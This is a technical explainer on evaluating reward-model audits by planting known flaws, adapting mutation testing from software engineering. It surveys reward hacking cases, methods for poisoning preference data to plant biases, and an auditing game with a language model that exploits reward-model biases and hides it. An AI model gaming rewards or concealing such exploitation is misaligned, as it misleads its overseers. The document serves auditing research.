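# Planting known flaws in reward models to measure how good audits are

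## Reward models, audits of them, and the reason for planting flaws

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to answers to prompts. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, adjusting it so that its answers score higher. This lets them train for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, for which nobody can write an exact rule, but it also passes the reward model's mistakes on to the policy. A reward-model audit looks for what the reward model wrongly rewards or punishes and produces a list of reported flaws. Because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real reward model, nobody can directly measure what share of them an audit has found. One way around this is to insert flaws on purpose, hide them from the auditor and count how many the audit finds. Software engineers have used a similar method, called mutation testing, to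 evaluate their tests since the 1970s.

### How a reward model learns to score

Developers typically start from an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and add one that outputs a single number. Sizes vary widely; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives examples from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The training data are comparisons. For each prompt x, a human labeller or another model has looked at two answers and chosen one. The reward model r scores both, and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

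P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Answer y1 is "Canberra" and answer y2 is "Sydney, without any doubt". If the reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.6, the difference is 1.2 and the probability that y1 wins is about 0.77. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose y1, the loss is 0.26 and training moves the scores only a little. If the labeller chose y2 because they liked its confident tone, the loss is 1.46 and training pushes y2's score up about three times as hard as it would have pushed y1's.

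Labels of the second sort do occur. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model trained on enough such labels can learn to give a general bonus for confident wording. If that bonus is 2 points, "Sydney, without any doubt" scores 2.6, the difference becomes −0.8, and the probability for Canberra drops to 0.31.

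Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *RewardExplainer* that comparing scores shows which answer the model prefers but not which feature of the answer caused that preference. An auditor has to find that feature by experiment.

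### How a small error grows into a habit

During training, the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. If the reward model gives a slight bonus to some irrelevant feature, training makes the policy produce that feature more often, and the next round then contains more answers with the feature to reinforce.

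This result is usually called reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the sum of true quality, biases and noise. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the average contribution of the biases during training while average true quality stalls or falls.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example, a verbal tic in ChatGPT, to a reward signal. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company had trained the model to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal for that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".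 Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Developers reused model-written answers as training examples, which put the tic back into the training data. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause.

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately produced more harmful cases. In place of a reward model, they used a language model that grades answers against a rubric. They added 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, between training steps 68 and 478. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score on the medical benchmark HealthBench from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

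In the other two settings nothing happened, perhaps because the policy produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. The risk from a flaw in a reward model therefore depends on the policy and the prompts, so an auditor who sees only the reward model cannot be sure which flaws will matter.

### What auditors do

The most common check of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The best of more than 100 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1. Such a benchmark shows which domains a model is weak in (the same model scored only 66.3 on following precise instructions) but not which feature misled it. The top-scoring model also may not provide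 the best training signal, since Malik and colleagues found that a policy can do markedly worse when its reward model descends from a different base model.

An auditor can look for the misleading feature by altering an answer in one respect and checking how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this method to features such as excessive agreement with the user, padding and vagueness. Across all the features tested, the model's preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This method only tests features the auditor has already thought of. Automated search removes that limit by having a language model propose candidate biases in words and test them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used it in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) and found that the Skywork model often favours answers with extra spaces between words.

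Explanations in words need checking because a plausible one may be false. He and colleagues use two tests. Adding the feature an explanation names to the losing answer should raise its score, and removing that feature from the winning answer should lower its score. They trained language models to write explanations for three reward models, and even the best combination's explanations passed both tests only 48% of the time.

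Other audits examine the model's internal activations. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five reward models by comparing their scores for contrasting answers. All five had a bias about length, though several newer ones, built to avoid favouring long answers, had overcorrected and gave long correct answers lower scores. The paper then averaged the activations over answers with a feature, subtracted the average over answers without it, and removed the resulting direction from the activations. This reduced the biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but sycophancy and a bias towards the style of particular language models persisted. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) also analyses activations, splitting them into many features and computing how strongly each one points towards a higher score. The split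 leaves some of the variation in scores unexplained.

### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns the test on altered text into a statistical procedure. It computes the reward model's confidence in pairs of answers before and after altering the text. Confidence here means the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the answer known to be better. A drop from 0.77 to 0.60 counts as damage even though the model still ranks the pair correctly.

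Of the ten kinds of alteration, five change the prompt through emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five change the answers through synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation into another language, or translation combined with greater length and formatting.

For each alteration, the procedure calculates an effect size by dividing the average drop in confidence by its standard deviation. It then tests whether chance could explain the drop. If the alteration has no systematic effect, a pair's confidence should be as likely to rise as to fall, so the procedure randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, recomputes the test statistic and repeats this B times. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1), where c is the number of random versions that match or exceed the real result. For example, if c is 4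 and B is 999, the p-value is 0.005.

At a 5% threshold, a faultless reward model would fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses, with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The standard procedure finds the largest number k such that at least k of the ten p-values lie at or below 0.05 × k / 10, and reports the weaknesses with the k smallest p-values. Their version divides each threshold by the estimated probability that the weakness does not exist, which makes the test more lenient where weaknesses seem common.

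An audit of 26 reward models reported that 21 failed on chat prompts. Synonyms and translation did the most damage. Confidence fell significantly in six of the ten scenarios for the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. Some of this drop may be justified, because a clumsy synonym can make a good answer worse.

The team also checked whether the failures matter for training. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on clean text and another on altered text. The higher the risk, the less often the policy trained on altered text beat the one trained on clean text (rank correlation −0.881). That is a strong correlation for ten models, but the altered training text contained the same ten kinds of alteration as the audit, so the result supports the audit's findings on those kinds and doesn't cover other flaws.

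### The missing denominator

Controlling false discoveries limits how many reported flaws are false, but it gives no information about flaws the audit missed. A reward model that overrates flattery could still pass all ten of Reward Auditor's scenarios.

The missing quantity is the fraction of the reward model's real flaws that the audit found. Auditors can count the real flaws they found by checking each one they reported, but to know the total they would need a complete list of the model's flaws, which would make the audit unnecessary.

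Four methods each found flaws in the Skywork model that the others had not. The benchmark showed that it has trouble with precise instructions, Reward Auditor showed that it is sensitive to synonyms and web links, the study of internals found biases related to length and hedging, and the automated search found a bias toward extra spaces. No one knows how many more flaws a fifth method would find. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy say that they have probably not found every bias. Their search turned up candidates in 7 of 20 prompt topics, and the empty result in the other 13 could mean either that the reward model is sound there or that the search is weak.

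More effort does not show whether an audit has found all of a reward model's flaws, because a flaw is a departure from true quality, which is usually unobservable, as Wang, Hao and colleagues note. There is also no limit to the features an answer might have, and some biases appear only on a narrow range of prompts.

Planting flaws lets an experimenter measure what fraction of them an audit finds, because the total is known. Suppose an experimenter makes 20 copies of a reward model, puts one flaw into each, and gives them to an auditor who does not know what the flaws are. If the auditor correctly reports 12 of the 20, the audit has found 60% of the planted flaws. That rate also helps interpret the same auditor's report on an untouched model. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, finding three real flaws at a rate of 60% would suggest about five in all, while finding three at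 a rate of 10% would suggest about thirty. That assumption is weak, since a flaw that someone designed may well be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Damaging the answers or damaging the reward model

Experimenters also insert defects on purpose to test reward models themselves, which is easily confused with testing audits. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had language models write answers with subtle factual errors, then checked whether reward models scored them below accurate ones. The defects are in the answers, and a failure counts against the reward model rather than an audit. Reward Auditor, which uses typing errors and synonyms, is the same kind of test. Such a test cannot show what share of a reward model's flaws it has caught, however many altered answers it contains.

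An experimenter who plants a flaw in a reward model knows what the flaw is, so a failure to report it counts against the audit. For example, the experimenter could run Reward Auditor on the flawed model. Reward Auditor would test the model with altered answers, and the experimenter would check whether it reported the planted flaw.

The bonus that Wang, Hao and colleagues added to their scorer was this second kind of damage. Because they knew what the bonus rewarded and could tell when the policy began to exploit it, they could grade tools that look for reward hacking in training logs. Two simple monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of six runs.

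*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) applies this design to an actual audit. The experimenters planted flaws in models that predict a patient's death or dependency, and kept the list of flaws sealed. The auditor, a language model, could only submit queries and read the predictions. In one model the experimenters reversed the effect of age on the risk of death, which changed the predictions for 96% of patients, and the auditor found the flaw in all three of its runs. In another they reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which changed 18% of predictions, and by a smaller amount. The auditor missed this flaw in all three runs, although a separate audit script caught it. An ordinary audit has no list of known flaws to compare against, so the three misses would have gone unnoticed.

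Auditing games put the flaw in the policy rather than the reward model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier game in which four human teams investigated a language model that had learned to exploit reward-model biases and to conceal that it did so.

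## How mutation testing grades a set of tests, and how the method carries over to audits

A programmer tests a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. If every test passes, the program may be right, or the tests may be too weak to expose its errors. Software engineers faced this problem before auditors did. Mutation testing measures the strength of the tests by deliberately introducing errors into the program and counting how often this changes the result of at least one test.

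Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a 1971 term paper, according to *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch). The first major publications came at the end of the decade. *Testing Programs with the Aid of a Compiler* (Hamlet, 1977) proposed storing tests in the program's text so that the compiler could check them, and argued that some finite sets of tests exercise a program's structure as well as any tests can. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), usually cited as the founding paper, argued that tests able to uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. This claim, the coupling hypothesis, is why mutation testers normally make only one small change at a time. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman collected and reviewed the more than 390 papers the field had produced by 2009.

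### The procedure

The tester first checks that the original program gives the right output on every test. If it doesn't, the tests have found an ordinary bug, which the programmer fixes before the tester continues.

A tool then creates the mutants by applying mutation operators, which are rules for changing program text. Typical operators replace a plus sign with a minus sign, replace one variable with another, or delete a statement. Each mutant is a copy of the program with one such change.

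Next, the tool runs the tests on every mutant. If a mutant's output differs from the original's on at least one test, the tests have killed that mutant. Otherwise it has survived. A mutant can survive because the tests lack an input that would expose it, and in that case the tester can write one and run the tool again. It can also survive because it is equivalent to the original, meaning that no input at all would produce a different output. Equivalent mutants don't count against the tests:

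mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calculates the mutation score of seven tests for a short program that converts line endings between operating systems. The tests kill one of four mutants, or 25%. But one of the three survivors is equivalent to the original program, so it is excluded and the score becomes one in three, or 33%.

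The chapter then adds an eighth test, a file with mixed line endings, which should kill both remaining mutants but kills only one. The other survives because the original program had a bug and failed on that file in the same way as the mutant. One of the textbook's writers had been using the program regularly and believed it to be correct. Comparing the mutant with the original showed no difference, and only a check against the correct output would have exposed the bug.

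### What a full score means

Offutt, in *A Practical System for Mutation Testing*, calls a set of tests mutation-adequate if its score is 100%. Such tests are adequate only relative to the mutants that the chosen operators produce.

An early formal treatment makes the dependence explicit. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, consider a program P, the function f that it ought to compute, a finite set of test inputs D, and a set Φ of programs "close to" P. P passes the test if two conditions hold:

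1. P(x) = f(x) for every x in D.
2. For every program Q in Φ, either Q computes the same function as P, or Q(x) ≠ P(x) for some x in D.

Suppose that P passes and that Φ contains a correct program Q. Q(x) = f(x) for every x because Q is correct, so Q agrees with P on all of D by condition 1. Condition 2 then implies that Q and P compute the same function, so P is also correct. The argument fails if Φ contains no correct program. Mutation testers therefore rely on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that programmers write programs close to correct ones.

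Budd and colleagues also give an example in which a full score fails to rule out a different program. It uses decision tables, which are small programs that choose actions according to yes-or-no conditions. A table with four conditions has 16 possible inputs, one for each combination of answers. For one such table, eight inputs are enough to kill every mutant that changes a single entry. But a second table, which differs from the first in several entries, gives the same results on all eight inputs and a different result on a ninth.

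### Why easy mutants inflate the score

The same tests can get very different scores depending on which mutants are chosen. For example, a function might return the larger of two numbers by returning a if a > b and b otherwise. Mutant 1 reverses the comparison, so it returns the smaller number. Mutant 2 ignores the comparison and always returns a.

| Test (a, b) | Original | Mutant 1 (comparison reversed) | Mutant 2 (always returns a) |
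|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3, survives | 3, survives |
| (5, 3) | 5 | 3, killed | 5, survives |
| (3, 5) | 5 | 3, killed | 3, killed |

The test (3, 3) on its own scores 0%, (5, 3) scores 50% and (3, 5) scores 100%. Any pair of unequal numbers kills Mutant 1, but a pair kills Mutant 2 only when b is larger than a. Every test that kills Mutant 2 therefore also kills Mutant 1, a relation called subsumption (Mutant 2 subsumes Mutant 1). Mutant 1 is redundant once a tester has found an input that kills Mutant 2.

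However, Mutant 1 does affect the score. Suppose the only test is (5, 3), which doesn't cover the case where b is larger. It scores 0% against Mutant 2 alone and 50% against both mutants. Now add eight more mutants that return the correct answer plus 1, plus 2, and so on up to plus 8. Any input kills these eight, so the score rises to 90%, even though the test still doesn't cover the case where b is larger.

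*Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) addresses this inflation with an efficient way to reduce a set of mutants to a minimal one. The result depends on which tests are used. For example, with only the tests (3, 3) and (3, 5), the two mutants look interchangeable, because (3, 5) kills both and (3, 3) kills neither. Adding (5, 3) shows that Mutant 2 is harder to kill and should be kept.

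Redundancy of this kind is common. Offutt counted 44 mutants for a three-line function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Mothra, the tool that produced them, had 22 operators, and Offutt and Untch report that the six that produced the most mutants accounted for 40% to 60% of the total but added little. Five well-chosen operators gave almost the same coverage as all 22, with between a quarter and a fiftieth of the work. In *Mutation Testing Advances* (2017), Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues conclude that the score is hard to interpret as a measure of test strength, because the share of redundant mutants is unpredictable and no algorithm can identify all of them.

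### From tests to audits

Each part of mutation testing has a counterpart in an audit with planted flaws.

| Mutation testing | Audit of a reward model |
|---|---|
| Original program | Reward model before anyone plants a flaw |
| Set of tests | Audit procedure, including the person or model that carries it out |
| Mutation operator | Rule for planting, such as "add 2 points for confident wording" |
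| Mutant | Copy of the reward model with one planted flaw |
| Kill | Correct report of the planted flaw |
| Survivor | Copy whose planted flaw the auditor missed |
| Equivalent mutant | Copy whose planted flaw makes no difference that counts |
| Mutation score | Correctly reported flaws / (all planted flaws − equivalent ones) |

The warnings about the score also apply to audits. If ten of 20 planted flaws are huge bonuses that any auditor would find, an audit that reports 12 flaws has found only two of the other ten. And if every operator adds a bonus for some surface feature of an answer, even a score of 100% doesn't show whether the audit would catch a reward model's trouble with precise instructions. Easy flaws also waste more effort in audits than in software testing, because each flawed copy needs a separate audit, while a computer can run a test on thousands of mutants.

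Mutation testing can also help explain why an audit missed a flaw. According to Offutt, a test must satisfy three conditions to kill a mutant: it has to reach the changed statement, the change has to put the program into a wrong internal state, and that wrong state has to carry through to the output. Audits have similar conditions. Suppose the planted flaw is a bonus for confident wording in answers to medical questions. The auditor has to try medical questions with answers that differ in confidence, the bonus has to change the scores visibly, and the auditor has to trace the change to the confident wording and report it. With a log of the queries, the experimenter can tell whether the auditor never tried a medical question or tried several and misread the scores.

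The analogy is weaker when it comes to comparison with the original. A mutation tool has the original's output and only needs to check whether the mutant's output is the same. An auditor usually receives one model and has to judge what is wrong with it. This would be easy with the larger-of-two-numbers function, because anyone who sees the answer 3 for the input (3, 5) knows that it should be 5. Reward model scores have no such clear standard. If a confident answer gets 2.6 points and a cautious one 1.8, the auditor must decide whether the confident answer deserved the higher score.

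The experimenter could also give the auditor the original model, but this would make the task much easier than a real audit, where there is no clean copy to compare with. The auditor could then score the same answers with both models and study only those whose scores differ.

The original reward model has flaws of its own, as the line-ending program did. An auditor may report one of these and miss the planted flaw, which is useful but doesn't count as a kill. A planted flaw can also interact with an existing one. For instance, some newer reward models score long correct answers too low, and planting a small length bonus in one might correct this.

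It is also hard to decide whether an auditor has found the planted flaw. In mutation testing, a computer can check whether two outputs differ, but auditors report in words. If the flaw is a bonus for confident wording, most people would accept "a preference for assertive answers" as a match, but "insensitive to nuance" is more doubtful. Long reports also have an advantage, because a list of fifty suspicions is more likely than a list of three to include something that resembles the flaw.

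Auditors also adapt, unlike a fixed set of tests. They choose each query based on earlier answers, so two audits of the same copy may end differently, and a kill has to be measured by how often the auditor succeeds. Subsumption becomes uncertain too, because an auditor who finds a subtle flaw in one run may still miss an obvious one in the next. An auditor who works through 20 copies of one reward model will learn how that model normally behaves and may recognise later flaws by contrast, almost as if the original were available. After finding three bonuses for wording, the auditor may guess that the fourth copy has one too. Using a fresh auditor for every copy would prevent this kind of learning.

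An automated procedure such as Reward Auditor, with its ten fixed alterations and numerical results, stays much closer to a set of software tests.

### Judges that must find the damage

In 2026, three groups of researchers applied mutation testing to language models that evaluate other work. They put defects in the work, not in the model judging it, so their scores measure how well the model judges. The model's task still resembles an auditor's, because it must recognise a defect that someone else has hidden.

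The resemblance is closest in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on class diagrams. A class diagram shows the concepts in a domain, such as the books and members of a library, with the attributes of each and the relations between them. The judge received a written description of the system and one diagram, and had to list in words what was wrong with the diagram without access to the undamaged version.

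The team used 11 mutation operators and 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions, 45 of them from a collection curated by experts. Five operators made mechanical changes, such as removing a class or an attribute. The other six had a language model invent something to add, such as a class from an unrelated domain or a technical detail that doesn't belong in this kind of diagram. An operator did not apply in three cases, which left 547 mutants. Combining three language models with two prompts gave six judges, and each judge evaluated every mutant once.

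Every operator also produced a short description of the defect, such as "the class Library is missing", so that the team could count kills automatically. A small language model turned this description and each of the judge's complaints into vectors, and a program counted a kill if the cosine similarity between the description and any complaint was at least 0.55. The team had set this threshold using 209 judgments labelled by hand. On those judgments, 86% of the kills the program counted were genuine, and it counted 95% of the genuine kills.

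The judges killed 82.4% of the mutants. The rate varied from 62.3% for a missing attribute to 97.8% for an attribute from an unrelated domain, with 95.8% for a class from an unrelated domain. Leaving out the two unrelated-domain operators lowers the average of the operators' rates by about 3.5 percentage points. Delcourt and colleagues suggest reporting unrelated-domain mutants separately as a check of basic competence.

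The score doesn't measure how many of a judge's complaints are valid, so human annotators checked 428 complaints that the judges had made about ten undamaged pairs. Although gpt-5.3-codex and gpt-5-mini had killed nearly the same share of mutants (87.1% and 86.6%), 63.7% of the complaints from gpt-5.3-codex were valid, compared with 35.5% of those from gpt-5-mini. A judge that makes more complaints has more chances to match the planted defect by accident. If each irrelevant complaint had an independent 2% chance of a false match, ten of them would produce a false kill 18% of the time, and fifty would do so 64% of the time.

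Across the six judges, the kill rate had a correlation of 0.62 with the share of valid complaints, and the two measures ranked the judges in the same order in 11 of 15 pairs. The human labels were themselves unreliable, since the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the complaints and another annotator settled the rest. The experiment supports using the kill rate to rank judges roughly, provided that someone also counts the false complaints.

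Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, dealt with false alarms by pairing harmful edits with harmless ones. Their judges read solutions to programming-contest problems and estimated the probability that each would be accepted. The team made 348 mutants, each with one defect, from 134 accepted programs. The four mutation operators moved a boundary by one, dropped the last round of a loop, turned an addition into a subtraction, or stored a number in a smaller type. The last was the subtlest and causes an error only when the number grows very large.

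The team also made 207 control copies whose behaviour stayed the same. They added a comment to some and, in others, changed i++ to ++i in a loop header, where both have the same effect. If a judge lowers its estimate for these copies too, it is reacting to the edit rather than a defect.

The comparison covers only programs the judge rated 0.5 or higher before the edit, because if the judge wrongly rejected the original, little can be learned from its score for the mutant. The judge counts as reacting if its estimated probability fell by more than 0.05. Accuracy in the table below is the chance that the judge ranks a random accepted submission above a random rejected one, measured on 517 real submissions. Guessing would give 0.50.

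| Judge | Accuracy on real submissions | Reacted to defects | Reacted to harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 225 of 296 (76%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 113 of 144 (78%) | 11 of 92 (12%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 161 of 287 (56%) | 14 of 179 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 137 of 200 (69%) | 1 of 129 (1%) |

The most accurate judge, DeepSeek, also reacted most often to edits that changed nothing. Claude was the least accurate and almost never raised a false alarm. Claude and Gemini differed in accuracy by less than the margin of error, but Claude was clearly better at telling defects from harmless edits. A judge's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor predictor of how well it spots planted defects.

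Amin and colleagues did not run the mutants against the contest's hidden tests, so a few supposed defects may have been harmless. They found 35 mutants in which the changed condition might never matter, and noted that such cases can only make the judges look worse than they are.

The control copies would be just as useful in an audit of reward models. Planting a flaw may involve further training, which can leave traces unrelated to the flaw. Auditing a copy that went through the same training without acquiring a flaw would show whether the auditor is reacting to those traces.

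### Using survivors for repairs

A programmer who finds a surviving mutant normally writes a test to kill it. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with rubrics, the lists of weighted criteria that a language model uses to score an answer. The rubric takes the place of the set of tests, and the answer takes the place of the program.

The first step was to build a set of operators from real defects. A language model compared the better and the worse answer to each of 1,000 tasks, identified what was wrong with the worse one, and grouped the defects into 201 reusable operators. One operator replaces a true statement with a false one, and another breaks a step in a calculation while leaving the conclusion unchanged.

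For a new task, Mubric generates a rubric and a reference answer, then damages the reference answer with the operators that fit the task. A language model checks that each change makes the answer worse. The judge scores the damaged and undamaged answers with the rubric, and the defect counts as detected if the total score falls by at least 8 points or the score on any one criterion falls by at least 2. Defects that repeatedly escape detection go to another language model, which rewrites the rubric. Mubric keeps the new rubric only if it penalises those defects better than the old one.

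One task asked for a tahini recipe. The damaged answer included the false claim that toasting sesame seeds fully removes their oils. The original rubric covered only the ingredients and the order of the steps, and both the damaged and undamaged answers scored 100. The revised rubric added a general criterion for factual accuracy, among other changes. Under it, the damaged answer scored 87.5 and the undamaged one still scored 100.

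Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 703 tasks for which the better of two answers was already known. With two models as judges, Mubric's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 57.27% of the time, compared with 49.78% for the best of six competing methods. The competitors often did worse than chance, presumably because ties counted as errors. Mubric's gain does not seem to come simply from the help it had from a stronger model, GPT-5.4. In a test with one of the judges, asking GPT-5.4 to improve the rubric without showing it any surviving defects lowered accuracy from 47.94% to 45.38%, while the full method raised it to 51.78%.

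Auditors could likewise learn from the planted flaws they miss. If they keep missing flaws that appear only in long conversations, they can add a check for them. Those flaws are then no longer a fair test, so the experimenter needs new ones to find out whether the audit has improved in general. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on real pairs of answers not used in the repairs.

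Mubric also replaced its 201 operators with ones that a language model invented for each task, and accuracy fell to 44.24%, below that of the unrepaired rubrics. The invented defects were poor guides for repair, even though they came from a capable model that had seen the task. Anyone planting flaws in a reward model has a similar choice between imitating documented biases and making up new ones. Mubric's result favours imitating documented biases, but it concerns rubric repair and doesn't show which kind of flaw would grade an audit more accurately.

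## How a flaw is planted in a reward model

An experimenter can put a flaw in four places: in the score after the reward model has computed it, in the comparisons the model learns from, in the model's weights, or, if a language model does the scoring, in its instructions. The choice determines how precisely the experimenter knows the flaw, what else changes with it, and what an auditor who can inspect the model's internals might notice. The running example is a bonus for answers that open with "Certainly".

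### A wrapper around the model

The simplest method leaves the reward model untouched and surrounds it with a small program called a wrapper. The wrapper sends the prompt x and the answer y to the model, receives the score r(x, y), and adds a bonus before passing the score on:

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + b · A(x, y)

A(x, y) is 1 if the answer has the chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the size of the bonus. In the example, A checks whether the first word is "Certainly".

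Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The reward model gives 1.5 points to "Ten minutes." and 0 to "Certainly! Three minutes.", so the right answer wins with probability 0.82. Adding a bonus of 1 to the wrong answer's score lowers that probability to 0.62, and a bonus of 2 lowers it to 0.38.

Adding a fixed bonus to the score gives more exact control than any other method. For example, every answer that opens with "Certainly" can gain b points while all other scores stay exactly the same. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested their automated search with a bonus for openers such as "Sure" and "Certainly". Wang, Hao and colleagues added the same form of bonus to their rubric scorer, using a second language model to check whether the feature was present.

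A can still introduce errors. A check for the first word is reliable but literal, so it rewards "Certainly not" and ignores "Most certainly". A language model that looks for self-praise will sometimes misjudge an answer, and the flaw then differs slightly from the one the experimenter recorded. The original model may also already reward or penalize the feature. If it deducts 0.3 points for "Certainly", a wrapper with b = 2 produces a net preference of 1.7 points.

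An auditor who sees only scores might notice how abrupt the flaw is, because "Certainly" adds two points and "Sure" adds none. An auditor with access to the model's internals would find nothing wrong in the weights or activations, but would see that the network's output doesn't match the reported score. Wrappers therefore suit audits in which the auditor can't see the model's internals.

### Altered preference data

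A reward model learns from comparisons, so an experimenter can also plant a flaw by altering some of them. In the altered data, answers that open with "Certainly" win more often than their quality deserves, and a model trained on them learns to favour that opening. The experimenter controls the data exactly but has to measure the resulting bonus after training.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, planted a flaw this way to test a method for removing biases. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative opinion about the answer, and the preferred answer was always the correct one. When the user's opinion was right, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer with probability 0.8. When it was wrong, they put the same phrase in front of the rejected answer with probability 0.2. If both kinds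 of prompt are equally common, the phrase is on the preferred answer in four out of five of the cases where it appears. A model given only the phrase would learn a bonus of 1.39 points for it, because sigmoid(1.39) = 0.8.

The team compared each reward model with an "oracle" trained on the same data without the phrase. They then varied how reliably the phrase indicated the right answer in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy differed from the oracle's by more than 0.15 in some tests and fell as low as 0.47, slightly below the 0.49 of a model that gave random scores. With the debiasing method, accuracy stayed within 0.05 of the oracle's and never fell below 0.63. The reward models were small networks on top of BERT, an older language model, so these results are weak evidence of how strongly a current reward model would rely on the phrase. The oracle is still worth copying, because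 it separates the effect of the planted phrase from errors the model would have made anyway.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced a flawed reward model without falsifying any labels. They trained a policy to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the other answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

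The reward model trained on these pairs learned to prefer answers containing the word "AI". The team tested it on 1,000 new prompts, each with two answers that were similar except that only one contained the word. The model gave that answer the higher score in 76.9% of cases, and the average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it.

A wrapper with b = 0.61 would produce the same average difference by adding 0.61 points every time. The learned preference was much less consistent, and almost a quarter of the pairs did not follow it, although other small differences between the answers may explain part of this. On the same test, four independent reward models gave higher scores to the answers without "AI", so the training may have shifted the scores by more than 0.61 points. Measuring the actual shift would require a copy of the same model trained on clean data.

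Altering a small share of the training data can be enough to plant a flaw. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that reward models became substantially biased about formatting when less than 1% of their training data was biased. Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into an ordinary dataset and saw the effect of the keyword once those pairs made up 5% of the data. These studies used different features and measures, and there is no general rule for predicting the size of the bonus from the share of biased data.

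Retraining may also teach the model something broader than the experimenter intended, such as a preference for "Sure", "Of course" and eager openings in general. An auditor who reports "a preference for eager openings" would then describe the flaw better than the experimenter's notes do. Reward models also take on preferences from the language models they start from, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found when they studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The experimenter should therefore train the flawed copy and the clean control from the same language model, with the same settings and the training data in the same order, so that only the altered comparisons differ.

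Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so an auditor won't find one suspicious part, but comparing the model with an unaltered one can still reveal the flaw. *Diff Mining* (2026) demonstrates this on a language model that was trained, for an auditing game, on 52 false claims about what reward models favour. The method looks for the words on which the trained model's predictions differ most from a reference model's. Some of the top words matched individual claims. On Spanish text, for example, they included colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. "AI" also ranked highly, but it revealed only the subject of the training material, since all the claims concerned AI reward models. The method would need changes to work on a reward model, which gives a single score instead of predicting words, but similar traces of training could help an auditor there.

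### Edited weights

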